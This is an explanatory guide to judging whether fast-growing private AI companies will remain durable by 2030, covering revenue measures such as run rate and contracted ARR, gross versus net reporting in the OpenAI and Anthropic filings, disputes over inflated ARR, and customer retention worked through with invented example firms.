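# How to judge whether fast-growing private AI companies will still be durable in 2030

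## What it means for a private AI company to be durable

For an investor or a long-term customer, durability is a company's ability to sustain a sound business at its present size for some years. Durability is hard to judge in young companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI). Many reached yearly revenues of $100 million or more within two years of their first sales, so they have little history, and most are private, so outsiders see only part of it.

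### Private companies and what they disclose

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its founders, staff and investment funds usually own it. In the United States, a listed company must publish audited accounts every year, while a private one can generally share its accounts only with its investors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was private until it listed on 19 November 2026.

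A young company that spends more than it earns covers the gap by selling new shares in a funding round. The first sizeable round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. A lead investor examines the company's books in confidence and agrees a share price with it, and the other investors buy at that price. The valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares.

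A private company's valuation can rest on the sale of a small share of it. Cognition, which sells a software-writing agent called Devin, raised more than $2 billion in its Series E in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, nearly double the figure in May (Parekh, 2026, *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*). If the $48 billion includes the new money, as is usual, investors bought about 4% of the company, and the price they paid set the stated value of the other 96%, for which nobody had made an offer.

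The public normally learns a private company's valuation and the sum it has raised, and sometimes its revenue. Revenue, the money a company earns from its customers over a period, is the figure that someone judging durability most wants and is least sure of getting. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies by a publication that covers start-ups and a venture-capital firm that funds them, is typical. It gives a valuation and a funding total for each company, but its only indication of revenue is a "High Revenue" tag. The figures come from the companies and from PitchBook, a database of private deals. An asterisk marks those the company did not confirm, including Waymo's valuation of $126 billion.

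Where firms do release revenue figures, Fortune (2025) found them "far from trustworthy" because some companies count trial projects and one-off deals as steady income. Fortune preferred data from Brex, a payments firm that can see what more than 35,000 of its customers spend on software. Those data are better evidence, though they cover only Brex customers.

### The kinds of AI company

The label "AI company" covers businesses with quite different customers and costs. Six kinds come up repeatedly:

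- A model developer trains its own leading general models and sells access to them. OpenAI is the largest that is still private.
- An application company sells a finished product for a particular task, usually on top of models that it buys or adapts. Cognition is one.
- An inference provider runs models for other businesses. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and Baseten sells it as a service.
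- A compute-rental company owns or leases data centres full of AI chips and rents them out. CoreWeave, which listed in 2025, is the best-known example.
- A data supplier sells training material that people have written or checked. Mercor does this for model developers.
- A robotics company puts AI into machines that act in the physical world, as Waymo does with its driverless taxis.

A programmer's subscription to an application company may pay for a model developer's services, and the model developer may in turn pay for rented chips and bought data. If the programmer cancels, four companies can therefore lose revenue. The boundaries between these types of company are also unclear. Newcomer and Bessemer list Cognition and Baseten under the same heading, "Developer Platforms", although Cognition sells a worker's output and Baseten sells computing.

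### How fast growth has become

Bessemer Venture Partners used to publish the Cloud 100, a yearly list of private companies selling software over the internet. The standard milestone was $100 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR), roughly the yearly value of current subscriptions. Companies on the 2016 list took an average of ten years to reach it. Bessemer's *The Cloud 100 Benchmarks Report 2025* (2025) reports an average of 7.5 years, and 5.7 years for the AI companies on the list.

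The AI 100 replaced that list in November 2026, and its companies are growing much faster. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) summarises Bessemer's accompanying analysis, which found that their ARR grew by 480% on average over a year and by 275% at the median. Cloud 100 companies had historically grown by 55% to 100% a year. At the median rate, a company with $100 million in ARR today had about $27 million a year ago. The average is far above the median because a few companies grew much faster than the rest.

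Bessemer's preferred measure is the number of months a company takes to reach $100 million of ARR. Buchanan lists about 5.5 months for Replit and 8 for Lovable, which both sell tools that build software from plain-language requests, 10 for the robotics firm Skild AI and 17 for Mercor. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts Lovable's ARR at $100 million in July 2025 and at more than $400 million the following March, when it had 146 employees.

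These months are not strictly comparable with the 7.5 years. Replit was founded in 2016 and Anthropic, which is listed at 12 months, in 2021, so their counts cannot start at founding. If the cloud averages do, part of the gap comes from the different starting points. Buchanan's list also has Cursor, a coding tool, at both 12 and 20 months. The change is real and very large, but the individual figures are not reliable to the nearest month.

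An earlier Bessemer study, *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), divided fast-growing start-ups into "supernovas", which took about a year and a half to reach $100 million of ARR, and "shooting stars", which took four years. Leading cloud companies took about seven. The supernovas often had thin margins and customers who did not reliably stay. The study covered only 20 start-ups (nextbigteng, 2025, *The State of AI 2025*), which Bessemer had picked for their success.

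The AI 100 and the 20 start-ups are collections of winners, and ordinary AI companies grow more slowly. Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) covers a broader set of private companies. Among 1,527 with annualised revenue (a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year) between $1 million and $20 million, the median AI company grew by 73% in the year to the end of 2025, against 39% for the others. Above $20 million, Standard Metrics found, the median AI company looked like any other. Growth of several hundred per cent is therefore typical only of the firms that make the headlines.

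### A definition for 2030

Software investors used to have a rough rule that size reduces risk, because to grow, a company had to show first that people wanted its product, then that each sale made money, then that the market was big enough. Ev Randle, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, argued in a June 2026 interview that this rule has broken down. According to 董's account in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*, Randle says a company can now reach well over $1 billion in revenue without having shown that its sales make money or that its product has a lasting edge. If that is right, revenue alone is rather weak evidence of durability, and durability needs a definition that does not depend on size.

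Here a company counts as durable if in 2030 it still earns at least today's revenue, from customers who pay more than it costs to serve them, without needing ever larger rescues from investors.

The revenue condition is deliberately easy to meet, since a company with $100 million in revenue now needs only $100 million in 2030. The cost condition depends on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It excludes companies whose customers stay only because the price is below cost. Walker (2025), in *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze*, thinks this describes many of the supernovas and compares it to selling dollars for 90 cents. At that rate, $100 million of revenue costs about $111 million to deliver, and each new customer adds to the loss.

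The condition about rescues needs the most care because almost every young company raises money, and a large round proves nothing. Rounds have grown. Bishop (2026), in *Madrona’s annual IA40 list shows an AI industry splitting in two*, reports that the venture firm Madrona had to raise its funding threshold for what counts as an early-stage company. CB Insights (2026) put venture funding above $200 billion for the second quarter running, while the number of deals fell to its lowest in a decade. A round is a rescue when the company needs the money to keep serving its existing customers. One way to tell is to ask what would happen if the company stopped expanding tomorrow. Some companies would reduce their losses and carry on, while others would run out of cash.

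Even that question is hard to answer for model developers, because they may not be free to stop. S&P Global (2026) judged in February that the leading developers had committed to computing, energy and data-centre projects worth multiples of their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts. S&P thought the arrangements might hold if growth continued. A developer in that position could keep all its current customers, serve each one at a profit, and still need a rescue because it had committed to spending that only a much larger company could afford.

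### What durability is not

Four other things are easily taken for durability, and each can come apart from it.

Mere survival needs only cash. According to Madrona's *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026), three companies account for 92% of the $410 billion raised by the 45 firms on its list, but the other 42 still average over $800 million each. A firm with that much in the bank could lose $150 million a year and still exist at the end of 2030 without a single customer.

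Fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for durability. A company that goes from $100 million to $400 million by 2028 but falls to $60 million by 2030 fails the definition, while one that grows slowly to $105 million meets it.

Profit is what remains after every cost, including research, sales staff and rent. A company with $100 million of revenue that spends $50 million on serving customers and $70 million on research and sales loses $20 million a year. But it earns more from each customer than it spends on serving them, and it could cut the $70 million if it had to, though a firm that must keep improving a model may not be able to cut much before customers begin to leave. Conversely, a firm can be profitable this year because of one big contract that ends next year.

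A durable company can still be a bad investment, because investors' returns depend on the price they paid. When the design-software company Figma listed in 2025, its shares went on sale at a price that valued it at $16.3 billion, by Bessemer's figures, and traded on the first day at a valuation of up to $60 billion. Even if Figma proves durable, investors who bought at the peak may lose money while those who bought at the initial price make a profit.

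### Three hard cases

Acquisition is the most common way for a private company to drop out of view. In 2025 Google agreed to buy the security firm Wiz for $32 billion, and Meta spent $14 billion on Scale AI, a data supplier, in what Bessemer calls an acquihire, a deal done mainly for the people. A purchase price does not show what customers will do next. Some of Scale AI's customers competed with Meta, which gave them an obvious reason to take their work elsewhere. When Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, Cognition bought the rest of the company, so the people and the customers went to different owners. An acquired business should count as durable if its customers still pay at least as much for the product under its new owner, even if the original company no longer exists. Buyers often don't publish that figure, and the outcome should then be recorded as "unknown",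 because counting every sale as a success would overstate how many businesses lasted.

A second difficulty is how to judge a company whose revenue holds steady while its market grows tenfold. Such growth is plausible. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly study by a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, put companies' annualised spending on using AI at $177 billion, more than four times the level a year before. A market that quadruples every year grows tenfold in about 20 months. If a firm's revenue stays at $100 million while its market grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, its market share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

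A company that keeps its existing customers but wins almost none of the new ones still counts as durable. A rule about market share would in effect require fast growth again, and it would fail a company with a small, loyal and profitable set of customers. A collapsing share could be a sign that the company is losing to its rivals and will lose its existing customers later, so it is better treated as evidence about what will happen by 2030 than as part of the definition. The company's investors may well be unhappy, but their returns are not part of the definition either.

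Handshake, once a job board, now supplies data to the AI industry. Newcomer and Bessemer rank it 48th and give it their "Best Pivot" award. Suppose a company like this has $100 million of revenue today and $100 million in 2030, but from a different product and entirely different customers. It is durable, because the definition concerns the company's revenue and not any one product, even though none of today's revenue lasted. Customer records and contracts can support a forecast about the company's current business, but not a forecast that its managers will find another one. An investor who expects them to is relying on the managers' ability to do so.

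### Firms A, B and C

Private companies seldom release enough figures for a full worked example, so the examples throughout are based on three invented companies. Firm A sells an AI application to individuals and small teams by monthly subscription. Firm B sells AI software to businesses on annual contracts. Firm C supplies training data to model developers.

All three firms have annualised revenue of $100 million, up from $25 million a year earlier. This 300% growth is a little above the AI 100's median, and at the old Cloud 100 rates the same increase would have taken between two and a bit over three years. An investor who saw only the two revenue figures would have no reason to prefer one firm to another, but their customers have made very different commitments. Firm A's customers can cancel before the next monthly payment, Firm B's owe the rest of the year, and Firm C's are a few large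 laboratories that order data when they have a model to train.

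## What a headline revenue figure counts

No accounting rule governs how companies calculate annualised revenue. A company may multiply revenue from an average month or from its best month by twelve, include contracts that have not started, and count either the full value of a sale or only the share it keeps after paying a partner. Two companies with the same sales can therefore publish quite different totals.

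### Four measures of revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for service delivered in a stated period. If a customer pays $120,000 on 1 October for a year's service, the company has delivered three months of it by 31 December, so its accounts for that year show $30,000 of revenue. The other $90,000 is deferred revenue, because the company has the cash but still owes the service.

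Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or the latest quarter's multiplied by four, so it assumes that revenue will stay at that level for a year. Reuters notes in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* that analysts find the measure sometimes misleading.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) counts only revenue from subscriptions. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* describes it as contracted and predictable. Investors adopted the measure in the 2000s, when software companies began to sell subscriptions. If a customer has signed for a year at a fixed fee, ARR is a fair guide to what that customer will pay over the year. AI companies that charge by use have little ARR in this sense, though many apply the label to their run rate.

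Contracted ARR is ARR plus the yearly value of signed contracts that have not started or that the customer is not yet paying for. Bessemer set out the measure in 2021. According to TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026), Bessemer also expects a company to subtract the revenue it thinks it will lose from customers leaving or spending less.

A firm might have subscriptions of $2 million a month, usage fees of $5 million in its best month, and signed contracts that have not started, worth $24 million a year. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR) in the strict sense is $24 million, from subscriptions alone. If it adds the usage fees from its best month and multiplies by 12, it gets (2 + 5) × 12 = $84 million. Adding the unstarted contracts brings the total to $108 million. Each figure uses accurate facts about the business, but the largest is 4.5 times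 the smallest.

The $108 million is too high even for contracted ARR, because $60 million of it is usage fees that no customer has agreed to keep paying. Subscriptions and contracts that haven't started total $48 million. If the firm expects to lose a tenth of its subscriptions and a quarter of the new contracts, Bessemer's adjustment reduces that to $21.6 million + $18 million = $39.6 million.

Recognised revenue for the past year would be different again, because it depends on all twelve months. If subscriptions averaged $1.5 million a month and usage fees $3 million, it would be $54 million. Any fast-growing company has the same gap between its headline figure and its recognised revenue. If Firms A, B and C grew steadily at about 12% a month on the way to $100 million, each recognised about $57 million for the year.

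### Gross and net reporting

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keeps a cut of the price. Axios gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Under gross reporting, the model developer records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, the developer records only its own share.

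Whether a developer reports partner sales gross or net depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that this depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and reports gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

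Reporting revenue as gross or net has no effect on profit, but it changes every ratio that includes revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $16, and the developer spends $40 serving the customer. The remaining $44 is 44% of gross revenue and 52% of net revenue, so a company that reports net looks smaller and more profitable.

The difference is modest for Anthropic. Reuters calculated that the company pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and that half of its 2025 revenue came that way, so net reporting would have cut revenue by about 8%. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a range of 6% to 10%.

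### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In early September 2026, OpenAI said it would exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the figure was close to $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. The headline called it annual recurring revenue, but it was a run rate and included much more than subscriptions.

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained the difference between the two figures. The higher one was "grossed up" to include the partners' share of sales because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, while the lower one used OpenAI's own method. Reuters' source gave the same explanation but said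 it "mainly" accounted for the gap. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI had lost customers or corrected its accounts.

Gross reporting adds only about 9% to Anthropic's net figure but seems to have added around 40% to OpenAI's, probably because of the terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under the terms in force in late 2025, as KnowTechie described them, Microsoft passed on to OpenAI roughly 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. A $100 sale there would give OpenAI $20 of net revenue, and gross reporting would add the other $80. On Anthropic's terms, gross reporting adds $16 for a $100 sale. If the 2025 terms still applied to all of OpenAI's partner sales, a $20 billion gap between its gross and net revenue would require about $25 billion a year of such sales. Neither company has published the figures that would confirm this.

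The episode did the most harm to anyone tracking growth. A reader who compared September's two figures would have seen revenue rise by about three-quarters within a month, from a little over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion. With the October figure, the rise is about a quarter.

Recognised revenue could have exposed the error. Reuters reports that OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its run rate had grown by 77% in the third quarter. Growth of 77% from $27 billion gives about $47 billion, which fits the lower figure but not the higher one.

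On the day of the correction, the Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, CoreWeave fell 8%, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. OpenAI's customers were still paying it the same amount as the day before. Investors had evidently taken the $70 billion as a sign of demand, when part of it was money that OpenAI's partners kept.

### What Anthropic's filing adds to its run rate

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must first file a prospectus with accounts for recent years. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter accounts. Outsiders could then compare its recognised revenue with the run rates that had circulated while it was private. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but they follow the same rules as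 the audited ones.

*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company's recognised revenue for that year was $4.585 billion, about half the run rate.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recognised $16.956 billion in revenue, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. A later amendment gave a run rate of about $81 billion at 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The two figures are compatible. If each run rate is one month's revenue times 12, the July run rate of $65 billion implies revenue of about $5.4 billion that month, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion for August and September. October's revenue was then about $6.75 billion, 17% above that average, which was itself only about 7% above July.

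A buyer of the shares had to decide which period's growth was typical. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports growth of 47% for the quarter, compared with 144% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter, and thinks rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's. If the slow summer was seasonal, October's jump came partly from people returning to work, and multiplying October's revenue by 12 overstates annual revenue. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that the filing with the $81 billion figure also included a warning that growth may slow.

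According to Sacra, the filing also shows that customers paid $26.3 billion for usage in the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue, and $6.9 billion for subscriptions. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $13.1 billion of usage revenue for the first half. Subtracting the first half leaves about $3.7 billion of subscription revenue in the third quarter, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic's ARR in the strict sense could have been at most that much when its run rate was over $65 billion, and many of those subscribers pay by the month.

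Usage revenue can grow without a new contract, because customers pay more as they use a model more. Much of Anthropic's growth came that way. But usage revenue depends on price as well as volume. Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other changes, chiefly higher usage, must have added about $6 billion. A price cut affects usage revenue immediately but may not affect a fixed annual fee until renewal. If the example firm cut its usage prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, its $84 million would fall to $72 million.

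Little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. Companies that file accounts must state their remaining performance obligations, which *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as deferred revenue plus the unrecognised part of arrangements that customers cannot cancel. Anthropic's obligations were $10.8 billion in June and $13.8 billion in September. The September figure equals about two months of revenue at October's pace, and the contracts behind it may run for several years. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's other contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, giving up some revenue now for more certainty later.

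Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $2 billion. Stricter enforcement would remove some of that revenue even if no customers chose to leave.

### The dispute over contracted ARR

Small private companies publish no such filing, and their headline figures led to a public dispute in 2026. On 17 April Scott Stevenson, the founder of Spellbook, a start-up that sells AI to lawyers, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups". He complained that companies were presenting it to the public as plain ARR.

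A headline figure can far exceed current revenue when contracts are back-loaded, meaning most of the payments fall in later years. *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics* (lesbarclays, 2026) singles out these contracts. If a contract pays $1 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and $8 million in the third, the seller can announce the yearly average of $4 million, or even the final year's $8 million, while the customer is paying only $1 million. If the customer can leave early, the seller may never receive the later sums.

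TechCrunch followed up the post by interviewing more than a dozen founders, investors and start-up finance staff, most of them anonymously, and found the practice common. Several investors knew of at least one prominent start-up that announced more than $100 million of ARR when only a fraction came from paying customers. It had yet to install the product for the rest. Another investor had seen companies whose contracted ARR was 70% above their actual ARR, according to Tokenfeed's *ai startups are reporting the revenue they expect to deserve* (2026), a summary of the report. At that ratio, a start-up that announces $100 million has about $59 million of actual ARR. The companies are unnamed, so readers cannot check these cases, and these interviews cannot establish how many start-ups do this.

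Defenders of the practice argued mainly that once one start-up in a category reports the bigger number, its rivals have to do the same or look as if they are losing. The pressure is real, and Fortune had described it a year earlier, when Cluely, which sells an AI assistant, claimed to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. It explains why founders exaggerate, but as a defence it would excuse almost any exaggeration that spread widely enough.

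Investors often know what the headline figure counts, according to TechCrunch's sources, and a lead investor who examines the books certainly should. But employees who accept shares in place of salary, and customers who want a supplier that will last, see only the published figure, so it can still mislead them. Investors also have a reason to let it stand, since a start-up that looks like the winner of its category finds it easier to attract staff, customers and the next round of funding.

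Contracted ARR is a legitimate measure when a company labels it and makes Bessemer's deductions. Large businesses can take months to install software, so signed contracts provide information about the coming year that this month's receipts do not. AIChief quotes Jack Newton, who runs the legal-software company Clio, crediting Stevenson with exposing "bad behavior on the part of some companies". Newton and Stevenson both have something to gain from closer scrutiny, because they compete for customers and capital with start-ups that may be behaving this way. The argument was still going on in late October, when *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) described founders and investors asking whether apparently comparable figures measured the same thing.

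### Revenue that is unlikely to repeat

A revenue figure can consist entirely of money that customers have paid and still be a poor guide to next year's revenue. The most common case is pilots, which are short paid trials, often funded from a budget for experiments. Ten pilots at $50,000 a month add $6 million to annualised revenue. If they end after three months and only three of the customers sign up at the same price, $1.8 million of that remains.

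Counting free credits as revenue is worse, because the user pays nothing. Start-ups hand out credits to attract developers, and AI Automation Blog's *Is AI Startup ARR Real or Just Marketing Math?* (2026) lists them among the items companies include in ARR. The blog is a weak source, and it is unclear how often this happens. Accounting rules would not allow free credits in recognised revenue, so a large gap between a company's run rate and the revenue in its accounts is one sign that it is counting them.

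One-off projects matter most for a company like Firm C. Its annualised revenue of $100 million might be based on a quarter in which it earned $25 million, including $10 million from a single order of training data for one laboratory's new model. Without that order, the quarter's revenue would be $15 million and the annualised figure $60 million. Firm C might well win another such order next quarter, and large projects can sustain a business for years, but multiplying the quarter by four assumes three more orders of the same size.

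Revenue is also doubtful when it comes from companies that fund each other. If a model developer invests $10 million in a start-up and the start-up spends it all on the developer's models, the developer has $10 million more revenue but no more cash than before. Anthropic's filing lists commitments to fund companies it has invested in, some still unpaid at the end of June. According to the filing, the value of these investments is not material, so even if those companies buy Anthropic's models, the effect on its revenue is probably small.

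Revenue can also come from a company's own investors. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and both sell its Claude models through their clouds. PitchBook (2026) wanted to see Anthropic's growth from existing customers excluding those two companies. That test is sensible but probably removes too much. When a bank buys Claude through Google's cloud, the money comes from the bank rather than an investor, and the bank can judge whether the product is worth the price. When Google buys Claude for its own staff, it may want the product just as much, but it also gains if Anthropic's reported revenue rises.

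### Questions to ask of a headline figure

The first question about the firm with the $108 million headline figure is how much of that amount its customers are paying now. The table continues from there with invented answers and shows the annualised revenue left after each one.

| Question | The firm's answer | Left |
|---|---|---|
| How much comes from contracts that have not started? | $24 million a year | $84.0 million |
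| Which month did the firm multiply, and what was the average of the last three? | Its best; usage fees averaged $4 million a month, not $5 million | $72.0 million |
| How much came from pilots and one-off projects? | $0.5 million a month | $66.0 million |
| Does the figure include free credits? | Yes, $0.2 million a month at list price | $63.6 million |
| Does the firm report partner sales gross or net? | Gross; partners keep $0.2 million a month | $61.2 million |
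| How much comes from its investors, or from companies it has invested in? | $0.1 million a month | $60.0 million |

Some of these deductions are matters of judgement. An analyst comparing the firm with others that report gross revenue should leave the partners' cut in, and should partly count a pilot that is about to become a three-year contract. The remaining $24 million of subscriptions and $36 million of usage fees should be kept separate, because the customers have made different commitments.

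A private company may refuse to answer these questions. An outsider can still find out whether the new figure uses the same method as the last one, and can compare it with any quarter of recognised revenue that becomes public. The example firm's recognised revenue for its latest quarter would be $17.4 million, because the free credits do not count. Four times that is about $70 million, which leaves about $38 million of the headline figure for the firm to explain.

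## Whether customers stay and keep spending

Even revenue that excludes trial projects, credits and partners' cuts can come from customers who will be gone in a year. Retention measures that risk by comparing what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually twelve months ago, ignoring anyone who joined in between.

### Gross and net retention

Gross retention counts only losses. Net revenue retention also counts the extra money from customers who now spend more:

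Gross retention = (starting revenue − departures − cuts) ÷ starting revenue

Net revenue retention = (starting revenue − departures − cuts + increases) ÷ starting revenue

Suppose a company had ten customers a year ago, each paying $1 million. Four have left, five pay the same as before, and one has raised its spending to $8 million. The company now receives $13 million from the group, so its net retention is 130%. It kept $6 million of the original $10 million, so its gross retention is 60%. A founder who quotes only the 130% can make customers seem satisfied even though four in ten left.

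One large customer now supplies 62% of the group's revenue. If it leaves next year and the other five stay and spend the same amount, net retention will fall from 130% to 38%. A company whose ten customers had all stayed and each spent 30% more would also have reported 130%, but it would lose only a tenth of its revenue if any one of them left. For a forecast to 2030, gross retention is usually the safer guide because it excludes spending increases, which can come from very few customers and can stop at any time. With gross retention of 60% a year, 13% of today's revenue would be left after four years.

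When customers pay by usage, even gross retention depends on how a company calculates it. If a customer pays $100,000 in January, $50,000 in February and $100,000 in March, a company that measures month by month records 50% for February and 100% for March, because gross retention doesn't count increases in spending. Multiplying the two gives 50%. A company that compares March directly with January gets 100%.

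### Cohort tables

A single retention figure mixes customers who joined last month with customers who joined years ago. A cohort table separates them: each row covers one cohort, the customers who joined in the same period. The table below shows invented figures for the annualised revenue, in millions of dollars, of Firm A, the seller of monthly subscriptions.

| Customers who joined in | June 2025 | Dec 2025 | June 2026 | Dec 2026 |
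|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Second half of 2025 | | 17.0 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| First half of 2026 | | | 38.0 | 23.0 |
| Second half of 2026 | | | | 65.0 |
| Total | 12.0 | 25.0 | 55.4 | 100.0 |

The first row shows revenue losses slowing as the cohort ages. The cohort lost a third of its revenue in the first six months, then a quarter in each of the next two six-month periods. This pattern is common because the least committed customers tend to leave first.

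Comparing cohorts at the same age shows whether newer customers are better or worse than older ones. Both 2025 cohorts kept about 67% of their revenue after six months, while the cohort from early 2026 kept 61%. Firm A may have advertised more widely and attracted people who were only curious, or a rival may have launched a better product. An investor who saw only the bottom row would have seen revenue quadruple in a year and missed the drop in retention.

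The table also shows that Firm A's annual retention is 48%. Customers who were paying $25 million in December 2025 now pay $12 million. Losing 6% a month would leave about the same share after a year.

### Firms A and B at the end of 2030

If Firm A keeps losing 6% of its revenue from today's customers each month, it will have about 48% of that revenue left after one year (0.94^12) and about 5% after four years, so those customers will be paying about $5 million at the end of 2030.

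The rate won't stay at exactly 6%, but the conclusion holds even if that figure is quite far off. The cohort from early 2026 has been losing about 8% a month, and at that rate less than $2 million would remain. If today's customers instead declined as slowly as the oldest cohort, about $10 million would remain. In each case, at least nine-tenths of the revenue Firm A needs in 2030 would have to come from new customers.

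To keep its revenue flat, Firm A must replace $6 million of annualised revenue every month, or $72 million a year and $288 million over four years. The yearly figure is higher than the $52 million lost from today's customers because some of the replacements also leave within the year. Firm A is currently selling much faster than that, since customers who joined in the last six months pay it $65 million. It is unclear whether it can keep finding new subscribers for another four years, and at what cost. If it spends $1 on advertising for every $1 of new annualised revenue, keeping revenue flat costs $72 million a year out of revenue of $100 million.

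Firm B has gross retention of 92% and net retention of 130%. If gross retention stays at 92%, about $72 million of today's $100 million in revenue will remain after four years. To keep revenue at $100 million, Firm B needs $8 million a year from new business or higher spending, a ninth of what Firm A needs. Its existing customers currently provide far more than that, since net retention of 130% implies spending increases worth 38% of revenue a year.

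If the 130% lasted for four years, today's customers would be paying $286 million at the end of 2030. That forecast deserves little weight, because a client that has given the software to all its staff has few ways to buy more. But Firm B's revenue will hold steady as long as increases in customer spending continue at about a fifth of their present rate.

Firm C's customers have no subscriptions to renew, so a retention ratio would mostly reflect when the laboratories happened to order.

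### Too few renewals to measure

Firm B's 92% retention rate is uncertain because it covers only the customers Firm B had a year ago, when its revenue was $25 million. If there were 50 of them, each paying $500,000, then 46 stayed and four left, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 81% to 97%. Over four years, the lower rate would leave $43 million of today's $100 million in revenue, and the higher rate would leave $88 million.

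Most of Firm B's current customers have not yet made that decision. Those 50 customers, including their increased spending, account for $32.5 million of revenue today. The other $67.5 million comes from businesses that signed annual contracts in the past twelve months and have not reached their first renewal. They may be just as loyal, but Firm B has no evidence of it.

Multi-year contracts can inflate the retention rate further. If only 20 of Firm B's 50 contracts came up for renewal and four customers left, the firm lost a fifth of the customers who were up for renewal. The other 30 could not have left, so the calculation should exclude them. An investor can ask for the renewal rate among contracts that were due, and a company with good retention has reason to provide it.

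Annual comparisons also miss customers who join and cancel between the two dates. A subscriber who joined Firm A in February 2026 and cancelled in August appears in neither the December 2025 total nor the December 2026 total. For a product that people try for a few months out of curiosity, the annual figure can leave out a large share of cancellations.

Trials paid for from experimental budgets distort net retention in both directions. A client that spends $50,000 on a trial and then signs a $500,000 contract has net retention of 1,000%, though it has only just become a regular customer. If another client stops when its experimental money runs out, the company's figure falls, even though that client may never have been a regular customer. A client's first renewal from an ordinary departmental budget, where the product competes with other spending, is much better evidence of whether it will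 stay than either of these changes.

Buyers showed signs of scrutinizing AI spending more closely in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a "sticker shock phase" among American companies and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 firms by the consultancy Bain, which found that the expected value from AI had not arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. But disappointed buyers don't always cancel, and the survey covered savings rather than cancellations. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter after the Axios report, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

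One enthusiastic group of employees can produce most of the growth in a large client's spending. Suppose a team of 20 programmers at a company of 2,000 people adopts a coding tool, and a year later all 200 of the company's programmers use it. At a fixed price per user, the client's spending has risen tenfold. It cannot rise tenfold again unless the other 1,800 employees, who do not write code, also want the tool, and the first year's figures are no evidence that they will.

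Charging by use also distorts retention when the work becomes cheaper. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its newer model reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. A fully satisfied customer who ran the same tasks on the new model would pay 40% less, and Anthropic would record 60% retention. The customer would have to run two-thirds more tasks to keep the bill level.

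### What outsiders can measure

Private companies seldom publish cohort tables, so outsiders turn to surveys, billing records and card payments. Each covers a different part of the market.

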